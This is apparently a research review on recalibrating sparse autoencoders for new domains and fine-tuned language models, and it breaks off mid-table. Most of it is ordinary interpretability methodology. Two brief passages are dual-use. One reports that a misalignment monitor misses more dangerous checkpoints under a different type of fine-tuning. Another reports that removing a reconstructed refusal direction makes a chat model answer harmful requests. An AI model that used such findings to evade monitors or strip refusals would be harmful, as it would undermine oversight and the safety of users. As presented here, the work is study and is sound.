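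Refitting the thresholds requires only the upper tail of each latent's pre-activations. With 16,384 latents and a million tokens, keeping the 10,000 largest values per latent means storing about 164 million numbers instead of about 16 billion. This covers any firing rate up to 1 percent.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, calibrated thresholds in nearly this way to count how often pairs of latents fire together in BatchTopK autoencoders for GPT-2 large. To make the counts independent of how tokens were batched, Levinson ran 5 million tokens through each autoencoder and set a threshold for each of its 20,480 latents so that the latent's firing rate was as close as possible to its rate under the batch rule. The paper calls this an equal-error-rate criterion. When a latent fires equally often under both rules, its threshold adds as many firings as it removes.

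With these thresholds fixed, Levinson measured firing rates over 35 million tokens. The autoencoder trained with the paper's new method and an ordinary one had similar distributions of rates, and neither had a long tail of latents that almost never fired. This supports Levinson's comparison of the two, but it does not show how far each latent's rate was from its calibrated value. All the data was web text from one source, so the experiment tested a change of firing rule but not a change of domain.

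Running the same calibration on a target domain would not repair much. The BatchTopK cutoff is nearly constant in large mixed batches, so a threshold fitted to match a latent's BatchTopK firing rate ends up close to the common cutoff. An offset that distorts the latent's rate under BatchTopK distorts the calibrated rate equally. Separate thresholds are useful only if the rates they are fitted to come from somewhere else, such as the source domain.

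Fixed thresholds of this kind can also miss their target once the inputs change. *Prox* (2026) describes this problem for a method that saves computation by skipping small activations inside a language model's feed-forward layers. The method sets each threshold at a quantile of at most 200,000 sampled activations. When the target was to skip between 40 and 70 percent of activations, the measured share fell short by 1.26 to 1.67 percentage points on average. A random sample of 200,000 is more than enough to estimate quantiles in that range, but it would contain only about 20 firings of a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens.

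*Prox* also calibrates layers in order, so each layer's sample already contains the errors from earlier layers. The same order makes sense when recalibrating autoencoders at several layers and splicing all their reconstructions into one model.

### Fitting thresholds to a loss

Instead of matching a rate, one can choose the thresholds that minimise the loss used to train JumpReLU autoencoders:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λL0(x)

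Here L0(x) is the number of latents that fire on the token, and λ is the price of each firing. Ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust a threshold in this loss, because a tiny change in θ leaves the firings on any given token as they were, and the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by differentiating the expected loss over all tokens:

slope for θ_i = (E[I_i | z_i = θ_i] − λ) p_i(θ_i)

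I_i = 2θ_i d_i·(x − x̂)

In these formulas, z_i is the latent's pre-activation, d_i is its decoder direction and p_i(θ_i) is the density of its pre-activations at the threshold. In the reconstruction x̂, a latent exactly at its threshold contributes half its value. Raising the threshold slightly turns the latent off on tokens where its pre-activation was just above the threshold. For each of those tokens, the squared error rises by I_i on average and the penalty falls by λ. The threshold should therefore rise while λ is larger than I_i and fall while it is smaller.

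They estimate the slope from a batch by averaging over tokens whose pre-activations lie within a narrow window around the threshold. Narrowing the window reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier. They use a width of 0.001 for inputs with a mean squared length of one. If a published autoencoder has its input scale C folded into its constants, the equivalent width is 0.001C. Recalibration uses the same procedure with both weight matrices frozen.

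If the shift pushes a latent far below its threshold, no tokens fall in the window and the threshold never moves. In the method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the latent's encoder bias also gets no gradient, because only tokens on which the latent fires contribute to that gradient. Correcting the offset directly, or starting from quantiles, can let gradient training adjust such a latent again.

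Anthropic's January 2025 training recipe uses a different remedy, a small penalty for every latent that does not fire. The penalty gives these latents a gradient, and Anthropic found it extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. With frozen weights, the penalty could only lower thresholds or raise biases, which might also activate latents whose concepts are absent from the new domain.

### Why the best threshold does not depend on the firing rate

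The density p_i(θ_i) multiplies the whole slope, so it affects how fast a threshold moves in training but not where the slope reaches zero. In a simple case, that point can be calculated exactly.

Suppose that the decoder directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Let u be the component of the centred activation x − b_dec along one latent's decoder direction. If the latent is silent, this component adds u² to the squared error. If it fires with value z, the component adds (u − z)² instead. Firing therefore reduces the error by

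u² − (u − z)² = 2uz − z²

If the latent measures the component correctly, then z = u and the reduction is z². Firing costs λ, so it is worthwhile when z² > λ. The best threshold is

θ = √λ

This result does not depend on the latent's firing rate, so fitting thresholds to the loss can give different values from fitting them to a rate. Suppose λ is 9, so the best threshold is 3, and a latent for French fires on 0.3 percent of source tokens and 3 percent of target tokens. Fitting to the loss leaves the threshold at 3, while matching the source rate raises it until 90 percent of the firings on target tokens are gone. Silencing the latent on a token where its value is 6 removes a penalty of 9 but adds 36 to the squared error, which is worthwhile only if the extra firings were mistakes.

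The result also supports using one threshold for all latents, as a BatchTopK autoencoder does, because latents with perpendicular directions all have the same best threshold, √λ. But real dictionaries have more latents than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular, and other latents may already reconstruct part of what a given latent detects.

Suppose that, on average, the other latents leave a share a of its value for it to explain, so that u averages az. Firing then reduces the error by (2a − 1)z², and the best threshold becomes

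θ = √(λ / (2a − 1))

When a is 0.8, the best threshold is 29 percent above √λ. When a is 0.5 or less, firing never reduces the error enough to offset the sparsity penalty. A new domain can change a by changing which latents fire together, so the best threshold can depend on the domain even though it does not depend directly on how often the latent itself fires.

If all activations double in length, the thresholds should double too, as the exact correction requires. Fitting the thresholds to the loss doubles them only if λ is multiplied by four. If λ stays at its source value, the penalty for each active latent is too small relative to the error it removes, and too many latents fire. Normalising the target activations to the source scale first avoids the problem.

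An uncorrected offset also distorts a threshold fitted to the loss. If the true component is u, the pre-activation is u + 1.5 and λ is still 9, the correct firings are those with u above 3. But each firing overshoots by 1.5 and leaves a squared error of 2.25, so firing lowers the loss only if u² − 2.25 exceeds 9, which means u above about 3.35. The fitted threshold therefore excludes correct firings with u between 3 and 3.35. Subtracting 1.5 from the bias removes the overshoot and makes 3 the best threshold again.

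### Aiming for a chosen L0

The λ that an autoencoder's makers used may be unknown, or may not suit the new domain. One can then set a target for L0 and let the loss find the price. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this in training with the penalty λ(L0/L★ − 1)², where L★ is the target. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained autoencoders ended up close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as those with an ordinary penalty. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues used a variant:

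penalty = λ(2/L★)(L0 − L★)²

If L0 is the average over a batch, the slope of this penalty is 4λ(L0 − L★)/L★, which is the added penalty for one more firing per token. The slope is zero at the target, λ when L0 is 25 percent above it, and negative below it. Training therefore tends to settle slightly above the target, where the slope equals the reduction in error from an extra firing. In the perpendicular case, every threshold then equals the square root of the slope.

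McDougall and colleagues apply the penalty to each token's count of active latents. This also penalises differences in the count between tokens, which may be unwanted on a domain that mixes simple and complex tokens. Averaging the count over a batch before comparing it with the target removes this side effect.

A target for L0 constrains only the average number of active latents, so minimizing the loss determines how often each one fires. Latents whose concepts have become more common can fire more often, and those whose concepts have become rarer fire less. Matching every latent to its firing rate on the source domain also restores the source L0, but it fixes how often each latent fires.

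### Changing k

TopK autoencoders have only k to adjust. Changing k changes how many latents fire on each token, but not their ranking. If an offset has lifted the wrong latents to the top, a smaller k removes correct latents and keeps the wrong ones.

The best k for using an autoencoder may differ from the best k for training it. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained with k active units, then used αk active units to produce features for classification, with α ≥ 1 chosen on validation data. They observed slightly better classification performance but did not study a shifted domain.

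Choosing k on a new domain requires a criterion other than reconstruction error, which usually keeps falling as k rises. The penalty λ on each active latent can provide one. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, the k-th largest latent is worth including if its squared value exceeds λ, so k can increase until the average square of the k-th largest pre-activation falls to λ.

TopK autoencoders can also run with a threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, as in a BatchTopK autoencoder. The TopK autoencoders released with *SAEBench* include a stored threshold, the average over tokens of the k-th largest pre-activation. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports that this threshold gives the same average L0 as TopK selection. Recomputing it on target data takes one pass through the sample.

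*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* tests a more flexible firing rule, a smooth activation function shared by all latents. After its initial fit, the new autoencoder matched the original JumpReLU or TopK autoencoder to within 1 to 3 percent of the original's reconstruction error, so changing the rule did little harm on the source domain.

### Training methods that set biases by firing rate

Two training methods set encoder biases from firing rates, much as a rate-matching recalibration would. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe does this once, before training starts. It uses a subset of the data to give each of the m latents a bias at which it fires on a fraction 10,000/m of tokens, so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token. Anthropic considers this initialization important for avoiding dead latents, but did not test it extensively in isolation.

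The recipe shows that setting a whole dictionary's biases from a data sample is practical. Its firing rates are unsuitable as targets for recalibration because they are only a starting point for training. In a dictionary of a million latents, each latent would initially fire on 1 percent of tokens, and a growing sparsity penalty would then make latents fire less often as training continued.

Grouped Bias Adaptation, which Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, keeps adjusting the biases throughout training. It divides the latents into groups with different target rates. In the main experiments there were ten groups, with targets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 percent down to 0.1 percent. Every 50 training steps, the method measures each latent's firing rate and changes its bias in two cases:

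- If the latent fires more often than its group's target, the method lowers the bias by a small fraction of the latent's largest recent pre-activation.
- If the latent fires on fewer than one token in a million, the method raises the bias by a small fraction of the group's average largest pre-activation.

Latents between these limits keep their biases, so the target works as a ceiling. Inputs are rescaled to length one, and the method never lowers a bias below −1, so a few latents for very common features can fire more often than the highest target allows.

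Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, with autoencoders of about 66,000 latents. At equal sparsity, it reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and better than training with an L1 penalty on the total size of the latents' values. It also did better than a version with a single target rate for all latents. Its latents were more consistent across random starts than TopK's, but L1 training was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. Setting the highest target rate at 5 percent increased reconstruction error, and Chen and colleagues suggest that such a low maximum makes frequent features harder to recover.

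These results support using biases to control firing rates, but the weights were changing at the same time. Chen and colleagues found that features tend to end up in latents whose target rate is near the feature's frequency. During training, a latent with a target of 0.1 percent can learn to detect a rare feature. A frozen latent can't change which feature it detects, so if that feature is common, a target of 0.1 percent makes the latent miss most of the feature's occurrences. Recalibration therefore needs a suitable rate for each existing latent, whereas the training method can assign rates to groups of latents almost arbitrarily.

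### Correcting the strength of each latent

Even a latent that fires on the right tokens may fire too weakly or too strongly. One extra number per latent, a gain that multiplies its value, can correct this. Wright and Sharkey proposed a scaling of this kind in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024), for autoencoders whose training penalty shrinks their values. Minder and colleagues built on it with a method they call Latent Scaling, which finds the gain β that minimises

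Σ ‖βf(x_i)d − y_i‖²

where f(x_i) is the latent's value on token i, d is its decoder direction and y_i is the vector that the latent should help to explain. If d has length one, the solution is

β = Σ f(x_i)(d·y_i) / Σ f(x_i)²

Minder and colleagues used the method to diagnose crosscoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that describe two models with one shared set of latents. A crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. They fitted gains on 50 million tokens to see how well each latent explained what the crosscoder had missed in the base model. If the base model lacked a latent's concept, the gain should have been near zero, but for some latents it was about half as large as in the chat model. This result and a second test on the reconstructions showed that most of the 3,176 latents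 were not specific to the chat model.

For recalibration, y_i would be the target activation minus the decoder bias and the contributions of all other latents. A gain of 1 means the latent already has the right strength. Overlapping latents need a joint fit, because separate fits would each correct the same error. If two latents with the same direction always fire together and their sum falls short by 1, separate fits would each add 1, and the sum would overshoot by 1.

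Gains also change when a latent should fire. If a latent should contribute only a fraction a of its value, setting its gain to a makes the best threshold √λ/a. When a is 0.5, firing never lowers the loss without a gain, but with one it does for values above 2√λ. Strictly speaking, a gain goes slightly beyond recalibration because it changes the length of a decoder column, though not its direction. Minder and colleagues did not use gains to repair an autoencoder on a new domain.

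### How much data the refit needs

The accuracy of an estimated firing rate depends on how many firings the sample contains. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens fires about 100 times in a million tokens. If firings are independent, the standard deviation of that count is about its square root, 10, so the estimated rate has a typical error of about 10 percent. The table gives the error for other rates and sample sizes.

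| Firing rate | 1 million tokens | 5 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 4.5% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 45% | 10% |

So Levinson's 5 million calibration tokens were ample for an average latent, which fired on about one token in 320, but not for the rarest. Firings also cluster within documents, which makes the errors larger. If the 100 firings come from ten documents, ten in each, the sample contains only about ten independent events, and the error rises to roughly 30 percent.

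A poorly estimated rate can still give a good threshold. For a latent with normally distributed pre-activations and a rate of 1 in 10,000, a 10 percent error in the rate moves the threshold by only 0.025 standard deviations. The risk is greater when tokens with the latent's concept form a separate cluster, with pre-activations far above those of unrelated tokens. If the calibration sample contains too few tokens with the concept, the quantile falls among the unrelated tokens, and the latent fires on some of them. If the sample contains too many, the threshold excludes only the weakest part of the cluster.

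Gradient training uses the sample less efficiently, since only tokens near a latent's threshold contribute to that threshold's gradient. Suppose an encoder row for Gemma 2 2B has length one and normalised activations spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions. The latent's pre-activations then have a standard deviation of about 0.021, roughly twenty times the width of a 0.001 window. With a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, the latent fires 1,350 times in a million tokens, but only about 210 tokens fall inside the window. Repeated passes over the same sample can compensate, but they add no new tokens near the threshold and can fit the thresholds to chance patterns in the sample. Measuring the loss and firing rates on separate target documents would reveal such overfitting.

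## The case for leaving the autoencoder unchanged

A frozen autoencoder often works well enough on a new domain, especially when the new domain is a chat model built from the base model the autoencoder was trained on. Even where it works less well, researchers comparing two models or two kinds of text need to measure both with the same autoencoder, because recalibrating it in between would change the measurement.

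### The first transfer tests

Experiments from 2024 tested whether autoencoders transfer between the base and chat versions of three open models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. The experimenters trained one autoencoder on each version, using the same middle layer and the same text, the Pile. They then ran each autoencoder on both versions' activations over 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, excluding the less than 1 percent of activations with unusually large norms.

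| Activations from | Autoencoder from | L0 | CE loss recovered | Rise in loss | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | base | 95 | 98.7% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Mistral chat | chat | 101 | 99.0% | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Mistral chat | base | 126 | 98.9% | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Qwen base | base | 22 | 96.6% | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Qwen chat | chat | 27 | 95.8% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Qwen chat | base | 18 | 97.6% | 0.24 | 0.41 |
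| Gemma base | base | 39 | 95.6% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Gemma chat | chat | 60 | 99.4% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Gemma chat | base | 219 | 25.3% | 6.99 | 15.99 |

The base autoencoders transferred well to the chat versions of Mistral and Qwen, judging by the language model's loss, but they left more of the variance in the chat activations unexplained than the chat autoencoders did. On Mistral, this happened even though the base autoencoder used 25 more latents per token, so some of the extra firings were probably mistakes. On Qwen, the base autoencoder used a third fewer latents than the chat autoencoder and left 41 percent of the variance unexplained instead of 24 percent, yet it raised the loss less.

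L0 rose in Mistral and fell in Qwen, while the CE loss recovered stayed high in both. Raising the threshold for Mistral and lowering it for Qwen might have corrected L0, but the experimenters did not try this.

On Gemma v1 2B, the base autoencoder's error on the chat model was 16 times that of always predicting the mean. Transfer in the other direction was even worse, with 6,928 of the chat autoencoder's 32,768 latents firing per token on average. The experimenters attribute the failure to unusually large differences between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions. Good transfer between one pair of models therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer between another.

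They also changed the text, using replies that Mistral's chat version wrote to about 50 instructions, and this hurt the autoencoders' performance more than changing the model did. On these replies, even the chat autoencoder's L0 rose from 101 to 168, and its fraction of variance unexplained rose from 0.31 to 0.46. The base autoencoder reached 190 and 0.50.

Finally, the experimenters fine-tuned the Mistral base autoencoder on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with 800 million for training one from scratch. This time they kept the very long activations, which the unmodified autoencoder reconstructed badly. Fine-tuning cut L0 from 170 to 86 and the fraction of variance unexplained from 0.68 to 0.35, close to the chat autoencoder's 0.31. Repairing the Qwen autoencoder in a similar way took 2.5 million tokens.

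The repair updated every parameter, including both weight matrices, so it does not show what new biases or thresholds would have achieved alone. The experimenters also did not check whether people could still interpret the fine-tuned latents. But the result weakens the case for recalibration as a way to reduce training. If less than 1 percent of the original training data is enough to fine-tune the whole autoencoder, freezing the weights saves much less training than a comparison with training from scratch suggests.

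### Transfer in later models

Lieberum and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B. They compared autoencoders trained on the base model with ones trained on the chat model, testing both on 1,024 of the chat model's replies. The base autoencoders raised the loss only slightly more than the chat ones did, but they were further behind on the fraction of variance unexplained.

Fine-tuning may mostly re-weight features the base model already has, while adding some chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next token. An autoencoder trained on the base model would miss the new features, which would increase its reconstruction error but hardly affect the model's next-token loss.

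*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports how much a *Gemma Scope* autoencoder raised the loss of the smaller Gemma 2 2B on 409,000 tokens of web text. The increase was 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, so the change of model added only 0.023. But an increase of 0.863 already multiplies perplexity by 2.4, so good transfer here means that the autoencoder was about equally poor on both models.

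Transfer seems to fail most often in the last layer. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that running autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B on its instruction-tuned version did not significantly raise L0 or the loss, except for those just before the model's final normalisation step. In a middle layer, the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the tuned one. The paper attributes the smaller increase to the test tasks being more robust to errors in the activations, not to a better fit.

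Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, found the same pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several passes. They tested autoencoders from the base model and the instruction-tuned model on six layers of the tuned model. In the five shallower layers, the two had nearly identical effects on the loss. In layer 27, the deepest tested, the base autoencoder raised the loss much more, especially on the model's own replies. They conclude that the base autoencoder lacks directions that the tuned model uses in that layer. Recalibrating the autoencoder's biases, thresholds and input scale could not add those directions.

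These were TopK autoencoders, which fix L0, so L0 could not reveal any misfiring. Their reconstruction score also divides the error by the activations' squared length without first subtracting the mean, so a large mean makes the reconstruction look better.

### Do the same latents fire on different tokens?

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) reports the broadest test. It covers six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and autoencoders trained at about 35, 55 and 75 percent of each model's depth. Each autoencoder had 65,536 latents, with 100 active on each token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web text.

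To separate the effect of the text from that of the model, Galichin and colleagues first ran the base models on chat conversations, then ran the chat models on the same kind of data. Moving to chat text increased the fraction of unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and moving to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models and chat text did about 9 percent better than the transferred ones, despite having a quarter as much training data. In the Qwen2.5 models, neither change made much difference, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

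These losses are moderate, and the new text again caused more of them than the new model did. The tests did not cover the last quarter of each model's layers, where *Llama Scope* and *DLM-Scope* found the failures.

One explanation for good transfer is that fine-tuning hardly moves the activations. Galichin and colleagues argue that this cannot be the full explanation. They compared base and chat activations on 10 million identical tokens and kept only the tokens on which the two had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 percent of tokens in a typical model, depending on the layer. On this subset they calculated two measures. The first is the explained ratio:

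ER = mean of ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / mean of ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

Here x̂_chat is the base autoencoder's reconstruction of the chat activation. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation is. The second measure is the intersection ratio:

IR = latents active in both models / latents active in either model

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents firing on each token, the two models share about 18 of them at an intersection ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing latents fire, and seldom creates new concepts. They call this feature drift. If they are right, a changed firing pattern is often a real effect of fine-tuning, and refitting the autoencoder to restore the old pattern would erase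 it.

The two measures support this conclusion less firmly than they seem to. When two vectors of equal length have a cosine below 0.9, they differ by more than 20 percent of their squared length. An autoencoder that leaves 15 percent of the squared length unexplained would therefore score below 0.75 on any token with a cosine that low. An explained ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 means that the reconstruction is reasonably good, but the latents behind it may still have changed meaning.

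A low intersection ratio could also result from misfiring. Galichin and colleagues rule this out because overall reconstruction is only 7 to 9 percent worse. But that figure is an average over all tokens, while the intersection ratio covers only the tokens that changed most. They also corrected for a difference in scale between the two models but not for a difference in mean. A constant offset would raise some latents and lower others, changing which ones rank in the top 100. Recalculating the intersection ratio after subtracting each model's mean would show how much of the drift remains.

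In their case study on Gemma 2 2B, they took the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a "refusal direction", then tried to rebuild it from the base autoencoder's decoder directions. The reconstruction from the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the 64 latents chosen in the same way from the base model. Only five latents were in both sets.

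The chat model therefore expresses more of this direction through latents that the base autoencoder already has. But with a cosine of 0.51, the 64 latents capture only about a quarter of the direction's squared length. The autoencoder's training data also affects how well it can approximate the direction.

### Why comparisons need a fixed autoencoder

If researchers use the same frozen autoencoder before and after fine-tuning a model, any difference in the latents can only come from the model. If they use a different autoencoder afterward, the difference could come from either the model or the autoencoder, which makes it harder to tell what fine-tuning did.

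Chopra states this argument most clearly. Because the autoencoders stay frozen, Chopra attributes any change in their latents to a change in the model's representations. The latents, measured after every 400 training examples, moved steadily away from their starting values, and moved furthest in the deepest layer tested. After 2,000 examples of the language-inference task, their similarity to the starting values was 0.874 in layer 7 and 0.557 in layer 22.

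Freezing the autoencoder rules out one cause of such changes, but it does not show that each changed latent reflects a changed concept. Chopra examined a small sample of ten disrupted latents in layer 22 after fine-tuning on that task and found that four were related to code, although the task involves no programming. Chopra interprets this as a side effect that fine-tuning had on unrelated features. Another possible explanation is that latents near their thresholds switched on or off because of a change unrelated to their concept.

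Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, checked a frozen autoencoder's measurements against other evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics examples and ran the same autoencoder before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25 percent of the total change. The model's accuracy on mathematics fell quickly when they set the most changed latents to zero, but changed little when they zeroed random latents. This is a fairly weak comparison, because most randomly chosen latents seldom fire.

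Zhang and colleagues' prediction test is more convincing. They gave the original model worked examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning it, and recorded which latents changed. Of the 100 latents that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. They could also use the predicted latents to estimate which subjects' test scores fine-tuning would affect most, with a correlation above 0.7. The frozen autoencoder evidently captured something real about the fine-tuned model. However, the method depends on each latent keeping its meaning after fine-tuning, and recalibration becomes relevant where latents don't.

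Other ways of comparing models have drawbacks too. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trained a new autoencoder at every checkpoint, or saved stage of a model's training. It then had to match latents between neighbouring checkpoints by how similarly they fired, accepting pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. Latents without a match counted as newly born or dead, so the number of births and deaths depends partly on that cutoff. Recalibration needs no matching because each latent keeps its directions and its place in the dictionary.

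Researchers can also train one dictionary on both models together, like the crosscoders Minder and colleagues examined. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which latents that seemed exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones. A toy model with known features reproduced this gap when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features. An apparent difference between two models can therefore come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

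A fixed dictionary is useful only while it fits the model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests this on Pythia-160M, using the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token predictions. An autoencoder trained on the finished model failed on early checkpoints. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint reconstructed them well, but they needed many more active latents, and their feature numbers did not match across checkpoints. The paper instead trains one dictionary on all checkpoints at once, with a separate encoder and decoder for each.

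### What refitting between checkpoints would change

Let f be the frozen autoencoder's latents and g the latents after recalibration. For the same token, let x be its activation before fine-tuning and x′ its activation afterwards. The measured change then has two parts:

g(x′) − f(x) = [f(x′) − f(x)] + [g(x′) − f(x′)]

The first bracket is the change that the frozen autoencoder detects in the model, and the second is the effect of refitting. Readers can't separate the two if a paper reports only the total.

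Each kind of refit can hide a different change. Restoring each latent's old firing rate would hide that a chat model apologises more often than its base model. Recentring the input would hide a feature that fine-tuning adds to every token, such as a constant representation of "I am the assistant". Restoring the old L0 would hide a change in how many concepts the model uses per token. Even refitting thresholds to the loss can change how often a latent fires, if other latents begin to fire alongside it.

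Researchers can preserve the comparison by storing the outputs of both the frozen and the recalibrated autoencoder. Alternatively, they can recalibrate once, on a sample from all the checkpoints, and use the same constants for every checkpoint, though these may not suit any of them perfectly.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes how interpretability researchers fine-tune a whole autoencoder in stages. They take the base model's autoencoder and fine-tune it first on the base model with the new text, then on the fine-tuned model with the old text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the new text. This helps to identify which changes come from fine-tuning the model. The same stages would work for recalibration, and would show whether the new text or the fine-tuned model had moved each threshold.

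Another option is to leave the measurement unchanged and recalibrate only the decision that depends on it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). The monitor looks for signs that narrow training, such as on bad financial advice, is making a model harmful in general. They fixed seven directions in the original model's activations, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and measured how far each checkpoint had moved along them. A separate statistical model converted the seven measurements into a predicted rate of harmful answers. The monitor missed 1.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints on new datasets.

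Nghiem and colleagues took a monitor trained on runs that trained small additions to the weights and applied it to runs that updated all the weights. It still ranked a dangerous checkpoint above a safe one more than 90 percent of the time, but at the old cutoff it missed about 22 percent of the dangerous ones. The seven directions were still informative, but the cutoff needed adjusting. Someone who uses a sparse autoencoder to raise alarms could likewise leave its latents unchanged and move only the level at which a latent triggers an alarm. This would not recover a latent that no longer fires at all.

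Nghiem and colleagues also tried a frozen autoencoder in place of the seven directions, and it missed 32 to 42 percent of dangerous checkpoints. It had only 256 latents, so the result may not apply to the far larger autoencoders that researchers normally use. But freezing an autoencoder does not ensure that it measures what its users care about.

### What average reconstruction can hide

The main objection to leaving an autoencoder unchanged is that most evidence that autoencoders transfer to new domains comes from averages over tokens and latents, which can look good even when many individual latents misfire.

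The autoencoders of Galichin and colleagues have 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token, so an average latent fires on about 0.15 percent of tokens. Suppose that the 100 active latents together explain 80 percent of the variance, or 0.8 percent each. If one average latent stopped firing and nothing replaced it, the unexplained share would rise by only 0.0012 percentage points. More than 800 latents could stop firing before it rose by one point. Someone using one of those latents to detect, say, medical advice could not tell from the average unexplained variance that it had stopped firing.

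The loss can be just as uninformative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions whose decoder directions are random and frozen. In one comparison, the frozen-decoder version explained 27 percent of the variance, against 81 percent for the trained autoencoder. Yet classifying text with the single most informative latent gave an accuracy of 0.71 for the frozen-decoder version and 0.77 for the trained one. The paper also reports that the frozen versions matched trained autoencoders on cross-entropy loss. If random directions can perform this well, a small rise in loss on a new domain is weak evidence that the original latents still detect their concepts.

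Better average L0 and reconstruction error after refitting would also be weak evidence for recalibrating. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders for base language models with autoencoders for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models' autoencoders had much lower L0 and reconstruction error, but the base models' autoencoders were far more useful for detecting machine-written text. Because the language models also differed, the comparison does not show that adapting an autoencoder makes it less useful, but it does show that neither L0 nor reconstruction error is enough to choose between a frozen autoencoder and a recalibrated one.

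## The case for retraining encoder and decoder weights

An autoencoder can rebuild an activation only from the directions in its decoder. If those directions express some of a new domain's concepts badly, changing the biases, thresholds and scales will not recover those concepts. Several experiments suggest that this problem is common on specialised text, and that training the weights on the new domain fixes much of it.

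### What a frozen decoder cannot rebuild

Recalibration changes the decoder bias and the latents' values, but every reconstruction is still that bias plus a sum of the old decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. In the usual designs, these values cannot be negative.

In a small example, activations have three entries, and the dictionary has two latents with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and a decoder bias of zero. In the new domain, a chemistry concept adds 3 to the third entry on one token in ten. The best reconstruction of the token (2, 0, 3) is (2, 0, 0), with a squared error of 9. Changing the encoder biases and thresholds affects only the first two entries of the reconstruction. The decoder bias can change the third, but it adds the same amount on every token. The best amount is the average, 0.3, which lowers the mean squared error in that entry from 0.9 to 0.81.

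The same calculation works for any concept that lies outside the dictionary and appears at a constant strength on a share p of tokens. The best bias removes a share p of the resulting error. A bias can therefore remove most of the error from a concept present on nearly every token, but almost none of the error from a rare concept.

Real dictionaries have more latents than dimensions, so they can usually represent at least part of a new direction, often by combining old ones. Suppose the dictionary also contains (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (−1, 0, 1)/√2. If both fire with a value of 2.12, they add up to (0, 0, 3). The reconstruction is exact, but it uses two latents instead of one, and a person reading them would see two other concepts instead of chemistry. If the dictionary has only the first of the two, half of the squared length remains as error. In general, if the best available combination has a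 cosine similarity of c with the new direction, it leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the squared length unexplained.

The frozen encoder adds a further limit. Each latent's value is a dot product with a fixed encoder row plus a constant, so the encoder may not produce a good combination of the old decoder directions even if one exists. Searching for the best sparse combination on each target token therefore gives a rough lower bound on the error after recalibration.

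Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild a refusal direction from 64 latents that they chose using the chat model. Even with strengths fitted to match the direction, the latents left 74 percent of its squared length unexplained.

Yet this partial copy still steered the chat model. Removing it from the model's activations cut the share of harmful requests that got a safe response from 100 percent to about 10 percent, as removing the true direction did. Adding it on harmless requests made the model refuse about half of them. A frozen dictionary can thus miss most of a direction's length and still keep the part that drives behaviour, so a high reconstruction error does not prove that the old latents are useless.

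### Training on the target text

The clearest early evidence for missing directions comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They gave each autoencoder 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens, used the same settings for both, and put both datasets into the model's chat template, so only the text differed.

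| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Rise in loss | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

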